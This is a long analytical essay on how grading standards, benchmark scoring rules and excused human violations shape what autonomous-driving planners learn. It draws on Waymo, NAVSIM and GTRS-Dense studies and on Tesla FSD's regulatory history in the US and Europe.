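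Other studies cover distance, speed, merging and traffic lights. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) analyses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which records traffic around Waymo's cars in six US cities. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates German traffic law into logical formulas and applies them to recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. *SinD 2.0* (2026) uses drone recordings of junctions with traffic lights in several Chinese cities.

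| Study | Rule | What counts as a breach | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdoll and colleagues | Following distance | Less than three seconds behind the next vehicle | Under half of drivers |
| Bogdoll and colleagues | Speed limit | Any speed above the limit | Under 40% of drivers |
| Esterle and colleagues, German data | Following distance | Too close to stop safely | About 8% of the time |
| Esterle and colleagues, German data | Safe lane change | Too close to the vehicle behind | About one lane change in four |
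| Esterle and colleagues, German data | Taking turns at a merge | Two vehicles from the same lane go in succession | About 1% of vehicles |
| *SinD 2.0* | Red light | Crossing the stop line on red | 18% at the site with the highest rate |

Most of the breaches in the Waymo data were small. Almost 80% of drivers kept at least three quarters of the three-second distance, and hardly any exceeded the speed limit by more than a third. Graders are most likely to miss small breaches, since it is hard to tell from a video whether a car is doing 30 mph or 33.

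These rates may not apply to a company's training clips. They mostly describe the surrounding traffic, while a planner usually learns from the car carrying the cameras, whose driver may be more careful than average. That driver may not be human, as in parts of Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset, which mixes manual and autonomous driving.

### How the definition changes the count

German law requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, but it gives no distance in metres, so researchers have to choose one to count breaches. Bogdoll and colleagues use the three-second rule, a US recommendation that requires 83 metres at 100 km/h. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which searches drone recordings of German motorways for dangerous moments, sets its parameters to match a German rule of thumb of roughly 50 metres at that speed.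 A driver travelling at 100 km/h, 60 metres behind the next car, would be too close under the US rule but not the German one.

Assumptions about reaction time matter just as much. Esterle and colleagues allow drivers one second to react, which adds 28 metres to the required safe distance at 100 km/h, and they cite this to explain why they found many more unsafe distances than an earlier study. The choice of denominator can also hide a problem. A quarter of all lane changes in their analysis are unsafe, but these take up almost none of the recorded time because each lane change lasts only a moment.

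The result also depends on which vehicles researchers exclude. Bogdoll and colleagues dropped every vehicle travelling below 80% of the speed limit to exclude parked cars and traffic jams. All of those vehicles were obeying the limit, so including them would have raised the compliance rate. In the health study, a full stop had to last at least two seconds, which is stricter than the one second required by the New York definition.

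Esterle and colleagues point out that a formula for a traffic rule is probably wrong if nearly every driver fails it, and they used real recordings to refine theirs. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but someone who keeps loosening a formula until ordinary drivers pass will end up with a rule that allows whatever ordinary drivers do.

Errors in the recordings can matter more than any of these choices. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that 71.7% of traffic-light states in that dataset were missing or unknown. Others were wrong, such as lights recorded as red while several waiting cars set off together. After the researchers filled in and corrected the states, the apparent rate of red-light running fell from 15.7% to 2.9%.

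The corrected figure depends partly on the driving it is meant to measure, because the method infers a light's colour partly from how vehicles move and is designed to favour labels under which most vehicles do not run red lights. If a driver did run a red light, the method could relabel the light as green. Most of the original 15.7% was probably label error, but the true rate may be higher than the corrected 2.9%.

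When a developer filters clips automatically, choices such as the assumed reaction time work like a grader's acceptance standard. Cutting that time from one second to zero would let more tailgating into the training set, just as a more lenient grader would. Unlike a shift in a grader's standard, the change would appear in the code, where a colleague could find it.

### What Waymo's path scores can hide

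Many benchmarks use no rules and score a planner by how closely it follows the path the human drove. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a rolling stop can score better on this measure than a correct stop made slightly late. It therefore also reports how often a planner fails to slow below a stopping threshold where a stop is required.

Waymo designed the ratings in WOD-E2E to improve on distance from the human path as a metric. But under the scoring scheme described earlier, a score of 8 can mean either one legal fault or two efficiency faults, and a developer can't tell from the score which the rater saw.

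Xu and colleagues do not report how often raters agreed. They show that the benchmark score rises from 7.14 to 7.39 as they add features that should help a planner in rare situations, which suggests that the ratings contain useful information. Two raters could still differ by several points on the same path, especially since they may deduct extra points when faults occur together. Raters also choose which three paths to score, so a test of agreement would have to give several raters the same three.

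Even perfectly consistent raters could not make this benchmark strict about rolling stops, because a planner does not have to match a rated path exactly to earn its score. If a rater gave a path s points, a planner near that path receives

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where d is the planner's distance from the path divided by the distance allowed. At speeds of 11 m/s (25 mph) or more, the planner may be up to 4 metres ahead or behind after three seconds and 7.2 metres after five. The allowance shrinks to half of that at walking pace. The benchmark takes the best result over the three rated paths, averages the two times and never gives less than 4.

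Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 11 m/s. The path that the rater scored 10 brakes evenly to a standstill in three seconds, then waits for two seconds. A planner brakes evenly to 2 m/s over the same three seconds and keeps rolling at that speed. It is 3 metres ahead of the rated path after three seconds and 7 metres ahead after five. Both gaps are within the allowance, so the planner's path also scores 10. A rater who saw it would have deducted 2 points for the missing stop.

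Poutine, the entrant that used this score as its reward in reinforcement learning, reached 7.99, the highest result among the entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail. They credit much of its gain to training on the benchmark's own score. In a case like the one above, the planner would have earned no extra reward for stopping completely, however strict the raters had been.

### NAVSIM's excuse for human violations

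The NAVSIM benchmark uses automatic checks to score planners on scenes from recorded human driving. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 80%, raising the average human score from 91% to 95%. The original score did not cover lane keeping or traffic lights, so the filter could not remove scenes in which the driver failed only those checks.

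Cao and colleagues added both checks in the second version of the benchmark, along with the rule that excuses a planner when the human driver broke the same rule. *CLOVER* (2026) writes the excuse out as a formula:

filterₘ(agent, human) = 1 if m(human) = 0, and m(agent) otherwise

Here m is one of the checks, such as obeying traffic lights, and a result of 0 means complete failure. If the human gets 0 on a check, the planner automatically gets full marks on it.

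The excuse is meant for labelling errors and justified manoeuvres, but Cao and colleagues warn that it could also hide important failures, because human drivers are not always safe. The excuse matters most for checks that can reduce the whole score to zero. For example, excusing a red-light violation can change a score from zero to perfect.

The formula does not account for how serious the planner's own violation is. If the human crossed the centre line for a second to pass a parked van, the benchmark does not penalise a planner for driving on the wrong side throughout. The planner could still lose points on other checks, for example by causing a collision.

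NAVSIM excuses a planner from a check that the human driver also failed, but Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* that the human's failure may not be real. The benchmark simulates how a car would follow each path, including the one the human drove. In one software configuration, a numerical fault sent these simulated cars kilometres off the road. The human driver then appeared to fail the road checks in almost every scene, so the benchmark excused nearly every planner from them.

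The researchers tested a simple program that drove straight ahead without any information about other road users. It scored 79.6 out of 100, while the human's own driving scored 74.0. When they calculated the car's motion without the numerical fault, the program scored 13.3 and the human 88.9. The fault directly caused the misleading ranking, and fixing it was enough to correct the ranking even with the excuse in place. But without the excuse, the fault would have been obvious because nearly everyone would have scored zero.

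In the same audit, the number of apparent human violations depended on how they were calculated. With the faulty calculation, the human driver failed at least one of three road checks in all 450 difficult scenes. The failure rate fell to 12.9% and 9.1% with two other ways of solving the same equations, and to zero with newer software libraries. Wei and colleagues could not determine how many published results the fault had affected.

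### From an excuse to a training label

An excuse in a benchmark affects only the planner's score, unless developers also use the benchmark's software to label training data. In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured what happened when one team did this for a planner called GTRS-Dense.

GTRS-Dense is a planner that chooses from 16,384 candidate paths. For every scene in its training data, software labels each candidate as passing or failing a series of checks. If the human driver failed a check, the software marks every candidate as passing it. The planner learns to predict these labels and uses its predictions to pick a path. A separate training term rewards imitating the human, so the planner is only partly an imitation learner.

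To recover the original verdicts, the researchers reran the labelling software without the excuse. They first tested their setup with the excuse on, which reproduced the released labels exactly in all but 10 of 103,288 scenes. The excuse had changed labels in 12,576 scenes (12.2%). In 11,237 of these (10.9% of all scenes), some candidates had passed an excused check and others had failed it, so the excuse erased a difference that the planner could have learned from. In the other 1,339, every candidate had failed the excused checks.

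| Check | Scenes in which the software excused it | Candidates that had failed, median scene |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 14,391 |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 16,380 |
| Driving direction | 876 | 16,317 |
| Time to collision | 18 | 16,384 |
| At-fault collision | 10 | 16,384 |

Over three quarters of the excuses concern lane keeping. A candidate fails the lane-keeping check if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for about two seconds outside a junction. A driver who gives a cyclist extra room can therefore fail the check without breaking the law.

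The traffic-light figures are more relevant to tolerated violations. The human driver appears to have run a red light in about 2% of scenes, although some of these cases may reflect errors in the recorded signals, as in Waymo's data.

The excuse also covered behaviour much worse than the human's. In scenes where it erased a difference in lane keeping, the median maximum distance from the centre of the route was 1.4 metres for the human and 6.1 metres for the excused candidates. Only 9% of the excused candidates stayed within half a metre of the human's path throughout. However, 82% of the excused candidates also failed another check, which usually still discouraged the planner from choosing them.

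The excuse changed only 1.4% of the training labels, all in scenes where the human had failed a check. In those scenes, it often reversed most of the verdicts on lane keeping. According to the theory of noisy labels, concentrated errors like these are the most harmful.

### What the planner learned from the excuse

Guo and colleagues tested how reliably GTRS-Dense ranked good lane keeping above bad in scenes it had not trained on. They measured the probability that the planner ranks a randomly chosen passing candidate above a randomly chosen failing one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The median was 0.71 in scenes where the human had failed the check and 0.98 in other scenes with a similar number of failing candidates. Hydra-MDP, a second planner trained on the same labels, scored 0.66 and 0.98.

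The planner also predicts whether each candidate stays on the drivable part of the road, a check that the software never excused in this dataset. Its ranking on that check was almost as good in the excused scenes as in the others, which suggests that the excused scenes were not simply harder.

A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence that the labels were responsible. The researchers trained the released planner for 300 more steps on each of three versions of the labels. One version kept the published labels, another restored the original verdicts, and the third left the excused checks out of training. They used three random seeds and tested the planners in 12,146 simulated scenes, scored without the excuse. The human had failed a check in 1,816 of these scenes, which are labeled "excused scenes" in the table. Each range gives the lowest and highest result across the three seeds, in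 points out of 100, relative to further training on the published labels.

| Measure | Original verdicts restored | Excused checks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, excused scenes | +2.5 to +3.5 | +0.6 to +0.8 |
| Lane keeping, other scenes | +0.3 to +0.7 | +0.2 to +0.3 |
| Plan consistency, excused scenes | −7.6 to −6.3 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Plan consistency, all scenes | −2.7 to −1.6 | −0.6 to 0.0 |
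| Overall score, all scenes | −0.2 to +0.1 | 0.0 to +0.2 |

Restoring the verdicts improved lane keeping, mostly in the scenes where the human had failed a check. It also improved the planner's ranking of candidates in unfamiliar scenes, from about 0.71 to between 0.82 and 0.84. However, successive plans agreed with each other less, which could make the ride less comfortable. Lane keeping and plan consistency were the only individual checks that clearly changed, and the planner did not become measurably better at obeying traffic lights.

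The overall score hardly changed, probably because lane keeping and plan consistency each make up only 2 of the 16 parts of the weighted average. Across all scenes, lane keeping rose by an average of 0.9 points, which adds about 0.1 to the total, and consistency fell by an average of 2.3 points, which removes about 0.3. A developer who looked only at the total would have concluded that the excuse made no difference. When the scoring applied the excuse, restoring the verdicts slightly lowered the total in two of the three runs, so a team competing on the benchmark has little reason to remove the excuse.

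These effects are modest, but the training was short and began with a planner that had already learned from the excused labels, so training from scratch might produce larger ones. The main effects persisted when the researchers extended the training to 530 steps. When they marked every candidate in every scene as passing lane keeping, the planner's lane keeping fell by 1.2 points. That test used only one seed, but it fits the conclusion that a planner trained on labels that mark violations as acceptable learns to tolerate them.

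The reference driver's score did not reveal the problem, just as the simulated expert's score did not reveal that its early braking would produce dangerous policies. The benchmark recorded the human as passing because the same exemption applied to the human too.

### Marking as passed, marking as failed or leaving out

Developers who remove the excuse must decide how to treat violations that were justified. Wei and colleagues report that without it, both the human's own driving and a strong rule-based planner can score zero in scenes with a lot of interaction. Their most extreme results, averages close to zero over the whole test set, come from the faulty configuration, so they are weak evidence of how much removing the excuse lowers scores under normal conditions.

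The evidence of that drawback is clearer in the training labels. With the original verdicts restored, Guo and colleagues found 1,589 scenes (1.5%) in which every candidate broke at least one veto rule. A system that enforced all of these rules would have no acceptable path to choose in those scenes. In some of these scenes the map or signal data may be wrong, and in others the driver may have had to break a rule to get past an obstacle.

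A third option is to leave an excused check out of training, so that candidates are labeled neither as passing nor as failing it. This is more honest when nobody knows whether the human had a good reason. After 300 steps, it improved lane keeping across all scenes by about 30% as much as restoring the verdicts did, without a clear loss of consistency. After 530 steps, the researchers could no longer distinguish its effect from zero. It therefore looks like a cautious choice, but there is little evidence so far that it produces a better planner.

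Human graders could also be allowed to answer "unclear" when they can't tell whether a driver had a reason to cross a line. The developer could then leave that judgement out of training and still use the others. If the only choices are "good" and "bad", the grader has to guess, and a tolerant grader will usually guess "good".

A narrower excuse, which nobody appears to have tested, might keep most of the benefit. The software could excuse only candidates that stay close to the human's path, so that a driver who edges around a cyclist does not make it acceptable to leave the lane altogether. With a limit of half a metre, it would excuse about 9% of the candidates that the present rule excuses in the mixed lane-keeping scenes.

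When a rule has one clearly correct action, developers can replace the demonstration. The pipeline in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* replaces the stop-sign recordings it rejects with a path from a rule-based program designed to stop the car with its front bumper half a metre before the line. The dataset also includes scenes in which the stop sign is on the cross street, so that the model learns not to brake for signs that apply to other drivers. Replacing demonstrations works less well for passing a parked van, because the right action depends on the traffic.

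In these experiments, a program applied the same fixed rule for excusing violations to every scene, so no grader's standard drifted. The study by Guo and colleagues therefore shows how tolerance in labels carries over to a planner, but not how graders become tolerant. It also studies scoring candidate paths rather than copying accepted clips, although both methods give a planner labels that count a violation as acceptable.

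The study did find one way labels can change while the rule stays the same. When the researchers ran the same labelling code on a newer Intel processor, none of 4,992 scenes matched the released labels completely, and in the median scene about half of the entries differed. The cause was a mathematical library that selects different routines for different processors. Forcing it to use the older routine restored an exact match in all but one scene. A company that labels clips automatically should therefore record the software and hardware it used, just as it would record which version of the guideline its graders followed.

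## Reports from companies that train cars on human driving

Tesla is the main public example of a company that trains cars on human driving chosen by human graders. Most of what outsiders know about its grading comes from a biography, former employees and regulators' files, none of which contain dated grades. Tesla's driver-supervised assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has broken traffic rules, but this doesn't show that graders tolerated the same violations in human driving, because Tesla deliberately programmed some rule-breaking.

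### A rolling stop written by engineers

In 2020, Tesla gave a test version of FSD a feature that let the car roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. According to Tesla's January 2022 recall report, the car could do this only if the driver had enabled the feature, visibility was good, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Our hypothetical clip shows almost the same scene.

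The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), objected to the feature. After two meetings with the agency, Tesla agreed to disable it in nearly 54,000 cars, although the company knew of no crashes caused by it. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issue because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the way was clear.

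Because engineers had written this tolerance into the software, NHTSA could examine when it applied and Tesla could remove it with an update. A network that learned to roll through stops from human clips would contain no such rule to remove, so the developer would have to change the training data, penalise rolling in further training or add a rule that overrides the network.

### The five-star standard

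According to Teslarati, Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff told Musk in December 2022 about training a network to mimic how people had driven in complex situations. Until then, Tesla's Full Self-Driving software had chosen its path with hand-written rules.

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk gives the clearest account of the grading, in the passage that Greenspun reproduces. Shroff explains that Tesla trained the network only on human driving from cases where people "handled a situation well". Labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded videos from customers' cars, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

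The network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million clips, and it became really good after about 1.5 million. At 30 seconds per clip, grading 1.5 million takes 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person, not counting time spent on rejected clips. That much grading requires many graders or a long time, so standards could differ between graders or change over the months.

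"Five-star" is also a loose standard, since most Uber passengers give five stars and a rolling stop rarely bothers them. But Tesla may have given its graders detailed stop-sign rules that Isaacson did not report. His account describes the standard at one point in time, so it can't show whether graders later became more lenient.

### What later labelers described

In 2024, Business Insider interviewed Tesla workers who labelled driving footage. Some said they were told to ignore certain road signs, and workers said their time was closely tracked.

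An instruction to ignore a sign is a deliberate guideline, not label drift, but its effect depends on the task. If workers outline signs so that software can recognise them, skipping one type may only mean that another team handles it. If they judge whether a driver behaved well, following the same instruction means accepting violations. Close time tracking gives workers a reason to prefer quick answers, though the interviews did not measure whether it changed any labels.

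Reuters reporters interviewed nine former labelers and a former self-driving engineer for an investigation that Carrier Management republished in May 2026. Five of the labelers said that clips of FSD driving regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One reported seeing a car go 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

Five labelers also described a hectic workplace where priorities shifted with directives from Musk and the engineers. Four former employees said that Tesla often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project covered railway crossings, after reports that Teslas had failed to stop at them. The Utah office doubled to about 300 labelers in the six months before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, and turnover was high.

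High turnover could easily shift a team's standard, as it did among exam markers. A project on near-misses could also shift it by making a rolling stop look harmless in comparison.

However, the labelers may have correctly marked speeding as bad while the engineers treated it as a low priority and worked on something else. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. Former employees who talk to reporters may also be more critical than those who stay.

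| Account | What people did | Does it concern human demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's recall, 2022 | Engineers programmed a rolling stop | No |
| Isaacson, 2023 | Labelers graded videos of customers' driving | Yes |
| Business Insider, 2024 | Workers labelled footage, some with instructions to ignore signs | Unclear for the instructions about signs |
| Reuters, 2026 | Labelers reviewed FSD's driving and annotated streets and road markings | Mostly not |

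Only Isaacson's account clearly describes the grading of human demonstrations, and it reports no change in the standard. The later accounts describe pressure and shifting priorities, but mostly in other kinds of labelling. Even together, the accounts do not show that Tesla's graders became more lenient or that such a change made its cars start to speed.

### Tesla's request to exceed the detected limit

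On its *Article 39* page, Tesla presents evidence for exempting FSD from parts of the international driver-assistance rules that apply in Europe. The company writes that the network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans", and that a good understanding of traffic rules is one of the "natural emergent properties" of this learning. If so, how well FSD obeys the rules depends partly on how well the people in its training clips obeyed them.

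One of the five exemptions would let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to drive at an appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic. To support this request, Tesla randomly selected 708 samples of FSD driving in Europe. In every sample, FSD was above the detected limit and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction.

After excluding slow traffic, Tesla had 680 samples. FSD was faster than the median surrounding vehicle in 12 of them (1.8%) and was never faster than the fastest one. Tesla concludes that FSD keeps to the flow of traffic.

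The study supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show how often FSD speeds or by how much, because every sample involved driving above the detected limit. The study also excludes empty roads. Part of the result is almost guaranteed, since a car in a single lane can't drive faster than the one ahead for long.

Tesla's other reason for the request is that the detected limit may be wrong. A car that reads a 100 km/h road as 50 km/h could endanger people by driving at half the speed of everyone else. This is a good argument for correcting misread limits, but not for exceeding limits that the car has read correctly. The study doesn't separate the two cases because Tesla compared FSD's speed with that of other vehicles, not with the true limit.

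The speeding may not come from imitation. Tesla's software sets a maximum speed, and the samples come from moments when a feature had raised that maximum above the detected speed limit. In Europe, FSD also has a setting called Speed Offset that lets drivers choose how far above the limit the car may go. Tesla designed these tolerances, as it did the rolling-stop feature. The network may also have learned to speed from human clips, but the study can't show this.

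### What the stop-sign failures mean

Tesla also tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities between June and November 2025. The cars passed 2,516 of 2,707 tests at stop signs (92.9%). Of the 24 kinds of interaction tested, only avoiding bus lanes had a lower pass rate. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in any of the tests.

A failure means the safety driver intervened to keep the car safe or prevent a violation. The 191 failures at stop signs could include rolling stops that the network learned from leniently graded clips. But the driver might also have intervened because FSD missed the sign, misjudged another vehicle or stopped in the wrong place. Tesla does not publish the reason for each intervention or the car's speed at the stop line.

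Even if a failure was a rolling stop, something in the training other than the demonstrations could have caused it. In the CARLA simulator experiments, for example, a policy trained on good demonstrations stopped badly just because braking was given less weight in training.

A car could also have passed without stopping completely. Tesla's criteria require the car to obey traffic law, but the safety driver decided when to intervene. A driver who saw nothing wrong with a slow roll could have let it continue and recorded a pass, so these results also depend on what the driver considered acceptable.

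The tests also covered few different signs. The 611 runs averaged between four and five stop-sign tests each, and the cars met the same signs repeatedly, so a few awkward junctions could account for most of the failures. Tesla's confidence interval of 91.9% to 93.9% treats every test as independent, so it understates the uncertainty about other stop signs.

### Choosing drivers instead of clips

Tesla also collects demonstrations in Europe from trained operators, who drive its cars to produce what the company calls Golden Manual data. They had driven 1,953,566 miles by the time Tesla prepared its evidence, about twice as far as FSD had driven in its European tests.

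This moves most quality control to before the drive. Tesla can tell its operators to stop completely at every stop sign, instead of relying on graders to reject customers' rolling stops. If an operator drives badly, the company knows whom to retrain. Operators also know they are recording for Tesla, which may make them more careful.

However, operators' standards can also drift. After months of driving through quiet junctions, they may start to roll through stops, so someone still has to check their driving. Tesla recorded no collisions in the Golden Manual miles, but it published no figures on how often the operators broke traffic rules.

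Trained drivers also encounter few rare events. Waymo kept about 0.1% of the miles it searched for unusual situations to include in WOD-E2E. At that rate, Tesla's Golden Manual collection would contain only about 2,000 miles of such situations. A company that wants many examples of a rare event, such as a child running into the road, will still need recordings from its customers and a way to select them. Trained drivers are therefore most useful for rules with one clearly correct action, such as stopping completely.

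The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has described an approach between the two, in which it scores its customers' driving and trains on data from the small share it considers experienced. This reduces the influence of bad drivers, but a good driver's recordings can still contain bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs. Drivers in the health study failed to stop fully in 62% of encounters with stop signs, so this habit isn't limited to an unusual minority. If Li Auto's score rewards smoothness more than lawful stopping, selecting the highest-scoring drivers could even increase the share of rolling stops in the training data.

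### The US investigation

NHTSA opened its investigation into traffic violations on 7 October 2025. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Electrek reports that the investigation concerns 58 incidents, including cars running red lights and crossing into opposing lanes.

In December 2025, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that it would assess whether FSD could detect traffic signals, signs and lane markings and respond to them appropriately. A car may run a red light because it failed to detect the light, or because it detected the light and responded wrongly. Only the second failure could come from copying drivers who ran red lights, and it could also have other causes.

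Tesla asked NHTSA for more time to answer. A keyword search had returned many records unrelated to violations, and in January 2026 the company still had 8,313 to review by hand. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 February. The number of violations Tesla reports will depend partly on what its reviewers count as a violation, so the agency may need to check a sample of the records they leave out.

The investigation was still active in May 2026, when Reuters counted four investigations into FSD and its predecessor, Autopilot. A separate investigation covers FSD's performance in poor visibility. After nine crashes, one of them fatal, NHTSA has upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage.

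In October 2026, the agency also began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition, so the claim remains an allegation.

### The European vote

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026 and supports its use throughout the EU. The main dispute is over speed. Claims Journal (2026) describes two functions Tesla offers in Europe. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's speed to the flow of traffic, and Speed Offset lets the driver choose a margin above the speed limit.

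That margin could originally be as high as 50%. In September, the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety, asked the EU to reject both functions. It argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that Speed Offset violates UN and EU rules.

Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* that a Belgian safety group found FSD speeding in 55% of the 30 km/h zones it tested in Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. That average is 47% above the limit, just within the margin drivers could select at the time, so the speeding might reflect the settings more than anything the network had learned.

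In November, the RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the maximum offset to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) adds that the offset will reset to zero each time the car starts, and that other speed functions will be off by default. In Europe, Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Germany had made its support conditional on the new name and the 10% cap.

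EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. In late November, Prior (2026) counted 12 states that supported Tesla. The responsible committee had planned to meet on 1 December, then on 7 December, and will now meet on 15 December (San Vicente, *Tesla FSD*, 2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote at that meeting as possible but not certain. In early December, the European Commission confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before approval (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

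The committee is deciding how much speeding to allow openly. It can cap the speed offset at 10% because the offset is a number in the software. It could not cap the tolerance of Tesla's graders in the same way, and capping the offset would not stop the network from copying a rolling stop.

### Should a car drive like the traffic around it?

Supporters of matching traffic argue that other road users expect cars to behave as human drivers do. A car that drives much slower than surrounding traffic can cause tailgating and risky overtaking. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that Germany's transport ministry accepted the 10% margin partly because slightly exceeding the speed limit can sometimes smooth traffic. Waymo has made a related argument about city driving. In 2025, it told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had made its robotaxis more assertive because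 excessive caution could hold up traffic.

A car can drive assertively without breaking the law, for example by promptly taking a gap at a junction or moving forward when it has right of way. Human demonstrations are especially useful for such behaviour, since it is hard to write down how large a gap should be. The dispute is about cases where human drivers routinely break the law.

Opponents object that a speed limit also protects people outside the traffic. Just Auto reports that the Swedish Transport Administration recommended a vote against FSD unless Tesla removed the speeding feature. The agency argued in its letter that an automated system that systematically speeds undermines both the rules and the safety gains it is supposed to bring, according to a paraphrase in tarantas.news' *Tesla's European dream just hit a Swedish wall*.

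Small differences in speed can matter a lot to a pedestrian. A car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 13.3 metres from 30 km/h. After the same distance, it would still be moving at about 18 km/h if it had started at 33 km/h, and at about 42 km/h if it had started at 44 km/h. A 10% margin is much easier to defend on a motorway without pedestrians than on a street where children cross.

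Matching traffic also makes the standard depend on how other people drive. A large fleet that obeyed the speed limit would slow many of the drivers behind its cars. A fleet that matched the median speed would leave existing speeding in place, and could reinforce it if human drivers came to treat the automated cars' speed as normal.

The argument for matching traffic flow is strongest in dense, fast traffic, where a slow car may create danger. It doesn't support the rolling stop in our clip, because an empty junction has no traffic to match. The argument for that stop is that it saves a few seconds when the driver is sure nobody is there, but a driver or camera can be wrong about that. A developer who wants to permit such stops should say so in the guideline and defend the decision publicly, rather than let graders decide clip by clip.

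### What a company would have to publish

Tesla's European evidence is unusually detailed in some respects, but outsiders can't check much of it. Tesla asked to keep the safety file behind its European approval sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails, obtained by Reuters, in which Tesla pressed the Dutch regulator, the RDW, to scale back its review. *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (newmobility.news, 2026) cites another Reuters report that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. The European Transport Safety Council asked the European Commission for an open process in an April letter, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (ETSC,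 2026).

Crash rates and intervention rates would not reveal drift even if they were completely accurate. To show that drift had happened, or to make a convincing case that it had not, a company would have to publish:

- **Every version of the grading guideline, with dates.** This should include informal instructions, such as an order to ignore a type of sign, so that outsiders can distinguish a deliberate change from drift.
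- **Acceptance rates for each month and each kind of violation.** The rates for lawful and unlawful clips need to be separate.
- **Grades on anchor clips.** These should include rolling stops and other borderline cases, with the number of graders and clips in each period. Where the car's log can settle a question, such as whether the wheels stopped, the reference grade should come from the log.
- **Results from regrading old clips, including rejected ones.** The company should report changes from "bad" to "good" separately from changes in the other direction.
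- **Changes in working conditions.** Dates of new time limits, pay rules and large intakes of staff would help researchers identify the cause of a shift.
- **The sources of the training data.** Outsiders need to know how much comes from customers, trained drivers and simulation, and whether reinforcement learning or fixed rules later alter what the network has learned.
- **The car's behaviour in each software version.** For stop signs, this means the distribution of minimum speeds near the line at a fixed set of junctions, measured with the same settings and before any human intervention.

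A company could publish most of this without releasing customers' videos. An independent auditor could keep the anchor clips, put them into the graders' queue and report the results.

These records would also help separate drift from other causes. If cars began to roll through more stops while grades on a good set of anchor clips stayed level, the graders' standard would be an unlikely cause, and investigators should look at the drivers, the training method or the settings. If the anchor grades became more lenient before the cars changed, drift would be a serious possibility. To confirm it, the company would have to run the training comparison described earlier, using clips accepted before and after the shift.
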